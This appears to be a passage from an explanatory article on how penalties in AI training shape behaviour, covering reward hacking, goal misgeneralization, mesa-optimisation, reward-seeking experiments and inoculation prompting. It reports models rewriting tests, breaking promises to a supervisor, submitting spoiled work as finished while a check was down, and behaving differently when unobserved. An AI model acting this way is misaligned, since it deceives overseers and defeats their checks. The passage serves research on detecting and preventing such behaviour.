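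Other experiments found no such loss. *DLER* (2025), from Nvidia, used the simplest length penalty, which cuts answers off at a limit. It attributes the usual loss of accuracy to poor training methods. With better methods, its models wrote answers over 70% shorter and were more accurate than those trained with earlier methods. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) trained a model to choose tools for questions about genomics. A charge on extra tools reduced the average number chosen from 2.19 to 1.19, and peak accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 49.2% without the charge. The two runs started from different initial weights, so the small gain may be due to chance.

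These results are consistent with each other if the charge first removes waste and does harm only once further savings require cutting something useful. A count of tool calls doesn't show where that point lies. The scoring rule in *RideWay* agreed with people's preferences in 90.6% of comparisons where the number of conversation turns differed, but in only 50% of those where tool calls were the sole difference, which is no better than chance. Some of the extra calls were avoidable, while others checked that a plan was feasible.

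Tang and colleagues' remedy is to find out which searches are necessary. During training, the model attempts each question with and without the search engine. If it succeeds often enough without searching, it is charged for every search. If it succeeds only with searches, it is charged for any beyond the fewest used in a successful attempt. If the evidence is unclear, it is charged nothing. Only fully correct answers incur the charge, so the model can't gain by guessing quickly, and charging starts only after accuracy has stopped improving.

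| Model size | Method | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| 3 billion parameters | Most accurate rival | 43.6% | 1.89 |
| 7 billion parameters | SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 |
| 7 billion parameters | Most accurate rival | 49.8% | 2.19 |

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, vary the charge with the difficulty of the question, much as Xiang and colleagues did for length:

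reward = correctness × [d + (1 − d) × e^(−β × extra calls)]

Here d is the share of attempts at the question that fail, and β sets the strength of the charge. With β at 0.5, a correct answer that used one call too many receives a reward of 0.70 if a quarter of attempts fail, and 0.90 if three quarters do. The model therefore has more freedom to experiment on hard questions. The average performance of three models was 7% to 10% higher than with ordinary GRPO, and tool calls fell by 18% to 25%. The method also gives some tokens more weight in training, so the charge may not account for the whole improvement.

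### Making evasion cost more than compliance

A designer can remove much of the incentive to evade a charge by charging for outcomes instead of signs of them. When Beigi and colleagues replaced the incomplete tests with the complete ones, hacking fell from 40% to 6% of solutions within 20 steps, and later to 3%. Hacking returned quickly when they restored the incomplete tests. But designers often use an incomplete measure because a complete one is slow, expensive or unavailable.

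A designer who cannot measure all of the harm can keep some measurements out of the reward, as Google does with its monitors. This protection weakens each time the designer uses those measurements to choose between versions. A designer who trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best monitor reading has selected for that reading, even though no version was trained on it.

Components are also less likely to evade a charge if they have never learned how. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for reward hacking, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning when all examples of it had been removed from the model's earlier training data. This filtering requires checking the data against the true goal, but only once. Where that isn't feasible, the paper recommends a penalty during training.

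Inspections raise the cost of the evasion methods that remain. Suppose an inspector on the server finds one hidden unit in ten and fines the component 20 for each one found. The expected fine of 2 brings the cost of hiding to 2.5, which equals the price. Any higher fine makes compliance cheaper. Even a fine too low to stop the hiding helps here. With a fine of 10, the components still hide everything, but they run 5.4 each and the total rises from 67.28 to 69.12, before the cost of inspections. Making hiding more laborious lowered the total because the extra effort was wasted, whereas a fine is only a transfer within the system.

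Other components can do some of the inspecting. In the DeepMind experiment, some agents that refused to use the flaw used a complaints channel to report those that did. This depends on the agents having no stake in one another's gains, which is not true in a cartel.

If a component responds to its instructions and surroundings, the chance of detection it expects matters as well as the actual chance. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability influenced whether it gamed its tasks. Announcing inspections may therefore deter some evasion, but a model that behaves well because it expects an inspection may behave differently when it doesn't expect one.

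Rates of evasion now vary widely between models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, on a benchmark by the security startup Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Models from five other developers did so in at least 10% of cases. Gray Swan argues that even low rates matter because agents have many opportunities to cheat every day. If the opportunities are independent, an agent with a rate of 0.8% has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, and an agent with a rate of 4.1% has a chance of over 98%.

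## What the component learns, and whether it lasts when charging stops

Suppose the server's charge is right, its meter is accurate, and A has settled at a load of 5. A may have learned to avoid harm by choosing the load that is best for A and B together. It may have learned to avoid charges by choosing the load that leaves A with the most after it pays 2.5 per unit. Or it may only have learned to run at 5 out of habit. As long as B runs at 5 and the price stays at 2.5, all three policies choose the same load and earn the same reward, so training cannot favour one over another.

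The policies produce different loads when A can run load without being charged. If B stays at 5, A also stays at 5 under harm avoidance or habit, but under charge avoidance it moves to 6.25, where its own payoff is highest. G then falls by about 1.6.

A's behavior after the charge stops also depends on whether training continues. If training stops too, A's weights no longer change and it keeps whatever policy it has. If training continues without the charge, the update step pushes A towards 6.25, even if A had learned to avoid harm. The coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained went back to hacking soon after they restored the incomplete tests.

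### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) then moved the coin, and agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, since only reaching the coin counted, but in training, going right had always earned the same reward as going for the coin.

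A success rate can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the coin in 59.1% of levels, while a program that ignored the coin and cycled through rightward moves collected it in 55.5%.

More varied training helps. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Training needs some cases in which the candidate goals lead to different behavior, but the differences can be fairly small.

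Varied training makes it easier to tell whether the component has learned a habit than whether it has learned to avoid harm or to avoid charges. If B's load varied during training and the charge were 0.5xy, the exact slowdown, a component that always chose a load of 5 would often earn less than it could. But the charge would equal the harm in every case, so avoiding one would always mean avoiding the other. The more accurate a charge is, the harder it is to tell from training which of the two the component has learned to avoid.

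### Two views of what reward does

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that a trained component may pursue a goal that differs from its training signal. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Training is one optimiser, and it may produce another, which they call a mesa-optimiser. The designer writes the training signal but not the objective the mesa-optimiser acts on, which forms during training.

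Suppose a robot is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach doors" and "reach red things" fit the training data equally well, and so do many other goals, but only one of these is the intended goal. This is one reason "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives for expecting most learned optimisers that do well in training to have an unintended goal.

Even when training data shows what the reward depends on, a system may not learn to pursue it. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But training selects systems by their behaviour, and a system that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises lamplight, so training may not favour the one that pursues lamplight.

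Substitute goals can also save computation. A robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors doesn't have to work out whether each action makes the building cleaner. It does well in training, but given the chance, it would scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Hubinger and colleagues infer that a penalty on computing time might make a system less likely to search at all, but if the system does search, the penalty favours substitute goals that take less computation to pursue. This is relevant to designers who penalise models for long reasoning.

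The argument is conditional because, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, a trained system may not search for anything, in which case it has no internal objective to go wrong. They also state that there is no complete theory of when substitute goals arise.

Other alignment researchers argue that reward shapes behaviour without becoming what the learner seeks. When a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever computations came before the reward, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. The robot needn't represent the reward. By the same reasoning, a charge weakens the computations that led to the charged act, and a component could learn to leave shared resources alone without having any goal about charges.

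Training selects for everything that accompanies high reward, such as full bins, just as strongly as it selects for reward itself. This answers the usual objection that selecting for high reward should produce systems that seek it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people ended up valuing food and company instead. Hubinger and colleagues use the same example to show that learned goals can differ from the training signal. On both views, a charge doesn't determine what the component will pursue. The disagreement is over how likely the result is to be a single coherent goal.

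Some systems do seek reward by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, cites the objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A clear example is a program that predicts the reward of each possible action and searches for the highest prediction. If its predictions include the charge, its design makes it avoid charges.

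Language models raise a further difficulty for the view that reward only shapes behaviour. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so if it reasons about what a grader will reward and then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning. This can't happen at the start of training for a robot that learns from scratch, because it has no concept of reward yet.

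How strongly charging pushes a component towards charge avoidance depends on the grader. *Demand characteristics a threat model for reward seeking* points out that when the scoring rules capture the intended behaviour perfectly, reasoning about the rules earns no more than doing the task. An accurate charge therefore removes the extra pressure towards charge avoidance, but it doesn't penalise charge avoidance.

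### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to test this. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour follows its beliefs about what its grader rewards. When the reward includes a charge, reward-seeking includes avoiding the charge.

Telling a model what the grader wants is unreliable, because the model may recognise the statement as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then took a coding test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish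 the task without it.

The models were checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it predicted would earn a reward, and that dependence grew during training. A designer who saw only the 9% would miss this and conclude that the late checkpoint was the more honest of the two.

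To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please users, the grader or the company's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. The o3 results come from coding tasks and a model without the safety training that a released product receives. The documents also made honesty more prominent generally, which may be why both copies of the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than before. The gap between the copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate of broken promises.

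According to the same paper, reward-seeking may be hard to train away. A model that correctly predicts how it will be graded receives full reward, so training has nothing to penalise. If the model misbehaves because it wrongly believes that nobody is grading, a penalty may teach it only that it was being graded.

OpenAI has published a sample of reasoning in which a model compares its options by how they would affect the "final reward". But *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* argues that the models people use every day are more trustworthy than a model that sought reward unconditionally would be. A dissenting reply argues that evidence of models seeking goals and rewards keeps growing.

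Other experiments suggest that one model can have several motives. *why do models task game* describes a task in which DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. The automatic check that would have caught a changed chart was out of service. In one run, the model met the time limit by spoiling the chart and submitted the work as finished. The researchers restarted this run many times from just before that decision. The cheating disappeared when they added a notice that the check was working again. A notice that the check was still out of service had little effect, so merely reminding the model of the check does not explain the change. This shows that the cheating in that run depended on the check being out of service and was not a crude habit, though the post doesn't estimate how common such calculation is.

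In the same environment, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept working after being told that the project had been cancelled and nobody would keep the results. Continuing could no longer gain them approval, so this behavior fits a learned drive to finish tasks better than it fits reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given setting, because a model's behavior may depend on graders in coding tasks but not in conversation.

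### What penalties taught in Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* tests a charge under nearly ideal conditions. The model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. It receives a solution file and a test file, and it can edit both. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, by rewriting the test to accept anything, or by changing the target. A short calculation shows whether the model solved the original puzzle.

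The main penalty experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. It first learned from examples written by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained hacks. Reinforcement learning without a penalty then brought its hacking rate to 96%. The penalty p changed the reward as follows:

reward = 1 if the tests pass and the answer is right

reward = 1 − p if the tests pass but the answer is wrong

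reward = 0 if the tests fail

Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought hacking below 20%, and larger ones worked better. This may be because a larger penalty lowers the chance of success at which an honest attempt becomes the better choice. With a penalty of p, a successful hack earns a reward of 1 − p, while an honest attempt earns 1 with probability q, so the honest attempt has the higher expected reward only if q is greater than 1 − p. The model therefore needs more than a 75% chance of solving the puzzle when p is 0.25, but only more than a 25% chance when p is 0.75. Even at the largest penalty, a successful hack still earns 0.25, which is more than an honest attempt that fails.

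The formula needs the true result to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In this environment, a program that compares files can make this distinction instead, because every hack alters a file. Most tasks can't be checked this way. The experiment therefore shows what an accurate charge can do, but not how to get one when hacks leave no obvious trace.

The penalties also reduced hacking on two sets of programming problems on which the model had received none. On HumanEval, hacks made up 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests after training without penalties, and 15% after training with the largest penalty. On LeetCode problems, the share dropped from 14% to 3%. Hacks there took a different form, such as code that returned memorised answers to the visible tests, so the model had learned more than to leave the test file alone.

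That still doesn't show that the model had learned to avoid harm. The instructions for HumanEval stated that only passing the tests would earn a reward, so a model that had learned to avoid charges might have acted as if hacking would be charged there too. The suppression was also incomplete, because the model still hacked more often on HumanEval than the original model, whose rate was only 3%. The carry-over results come from one model, and another model judged what counted as a hack. Its judgments had moderate to substantial agreement with human labels.

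### Inoculation and filtered data

Inoculation prompting is nearly the opposite of a penalty. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leave it out when people use the model. They hope the model will learn to hack only when asked. They found that the prompts that best elicited the behaviour before training also protected best against it.

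*Countdown-Code* compared this method with penalties, with a strict warning against tampering, and with removing every hack from the initial examples.

| Method | What the designer needs | Hacking | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A check of every attempt | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Inoculation | A description of the loophole | Almost none once the request was gone | Fell early, then partly recovered |
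| Strict warning | A description of forbidden acts | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Filtered examples | The true results, once | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |

Inoculation does not require checking the true result, but the model hacked in nearly every training attempt. Unlike a model trained on filtered examples, it still knew how to hack after training, and only the prompt to do so had been removed.

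In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to misbehave in unrelated ways. Inoculation removed the problem on standard tests, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the inoculation request. Some harmless prompts triggered it, as did prompts with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies use the method. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, where a model copies examples, not reinforcement learning.

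*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation request as a learned trigger and tests a remedy: showing the model the request again while training it to answer as it would without the request. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to an earlier stage of training. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, the rate of misaligned answers on risky-advice questions was 0.21 with the method and 0.49 without it. On other questions, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the risky-advice questions and about equally well on the rest.

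### How far hacking and restraint spread

Training on hacks can make a model more sensitive to a grader's preferences as well as change how often it hacks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of how models respond to a grader's supposed preference in coding style. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack shifted towards that preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The change was far smaller in a hacking version of Kimi K2.5, which had learned to hack less strongly. A model can also hack from a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without representing the grader at all (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

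Training on good examples can hide bad behaviour without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were when the prompt asked for the answer in a template that looked like code. In a separate experiment, models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of harmless conversation still misbehaved under such prompts. Similarly, a component that is charged only in some contexts could behave well wherever the designer charges and tests it, and keep its old behaviour elsewhere.

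Restraint can also fade if later training rewards the opposite behavior. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded it for breaking those rules. In one experiment, they rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems.

| Share of disguised requests that received harmful answers | Rule-trained models | Original model |
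|---|---|---|
| Halfway through the new training | 60% | 82% |
| At the end | About equal to the original model | About equal to the rule-trained models |

A version that never learned the rule against harm resisted for about as long, so the delay didn't come from that rule. In 92% of the rule-trained models' harmful answers, the preceding reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training.

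In the other experiment, the new training rewarded hacks in coding tasks. The rule-trained models learned to hack on similar tasks, but they hacked less than the original model on short writing tasks unlike the ones in training. The effect of the rule training therefore lasted mainly on tasks unlike those the new training rewarded. Khursheed and colleagues cite other mixed evidence. In one study, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further capabilities training, while in another, a small amount of conflicting data erased the effects of earlier alignment training.

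### When a fine raises the behaviour it punishes

In a well-known economics study, a charge backfired and removing it didn't help. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. Parents sometimes collected their children late, which forced a teacher to stay behind. In week 5, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. They dropped it in week 17.

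| Average late collections per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini explain the result by what parents learned from the fine. The contract didn't specify what would happen to those who came late, so parents may have feared something serious, such as losing their place, if they were late too often. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect, and dropping it didn't bring back the uncertainty. The researchers don't claim that every fine works this way, and they expect that a very large one would have stopped the lateness.

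*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) found the same pattern in another ten centres, using records for each family. Lateness rose further after the fine ended, and the increase under the fine was largest among families who had often been late before the fine began.

Much of this doesn't apply to a charge in training. Parents read a notice and drew a conclusion from it, whereas a weight update directly makes charged acts rarer, whether or not the component could infer anything from the charge. The effect also persists for a different reason, since a model with fixed weights keeps its policy by default, while parents were free to change their behaviour every day.

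The comparison is closer when a language model is given the price in writing, as the parents were in the notice. If a designer replaces "don't use the restricted tool" with "using the restricted tool costs 5 points", the model may infer that using the tool is now acceptable for anyone who pays. This is a conjecture, since the day-care studies tested only people. It suggests keeping the instruction alongside the price and stating that paying doesn't make the act permissible.

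### Tests that separate harm avoidance, charge avoidance and habit

A designer can distinguish the possibilities by freezing the component's weights, so that the test doesn't retrain it, and then changing the harm and the charge separately. The table gives the load A would choose to put on the server under each policy. B's load stays at 5 except in the last row, and A has information about each change.

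| Change | Avoids harm | Avoids charges | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator removes the charge | 5 | 6.25 | 5 |
| The meter registers only half of A's load | 5 | About 5.6 | 5 |
| An unmetered side queue opens | 5 | 6.25, all in the side queue | 5 |
| B shuts down but the charge remains | 7.5 | 6.25 | 5 |

A designer can detect charge avoidance by removing the charge, weakening the meter or letting the component do harm without being charged, but none of these tests distinguishes harm avoidance from habit. To tell those two apart, the designer has to remove the harm and leave the charge in place. For example, when B shuts down, A's load no longer slows anyone, so A should use the spare capacity if it responds to harm.

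The same test works for an assistant that is charged for each search because searches slow a shared service. The designer can tell it that the service is idle for the night, keep the charge in place, and see whether it searches more. If it doesn't, it is probably responding to the charge or following a habit. Lowering the charge while the service is busy would then show which.

The component has to detect that charging has stopped and treat the change as real. A model that hasn't registered the change will behave as before under any of these policies, which could make charge avoidance look like harm avoidance. A model that detects a possible test may do what it predicts the tester wants. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tries to remove the guesswork by telling the model that the situation is a test of reward hacking and, in some versions, that the developers don't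 want the behaviour. If the model still hacks for the reward, misunderstanding what the developers want is unlikely to be the reason. Training on invented documents avoids putting the claim in the prompt, but it takes more resources and may change other beliefs.

The tests should also include situations that resemble training, because Dubiński and colleagues' models looked safe until a prompt contained cues familiar from training. The tests should score the model's actions as well as its written reasoning, since training can stop a model from mentioning a shortcut without stopping it from using the shortcut, as happened in Google's accidental penalty run.
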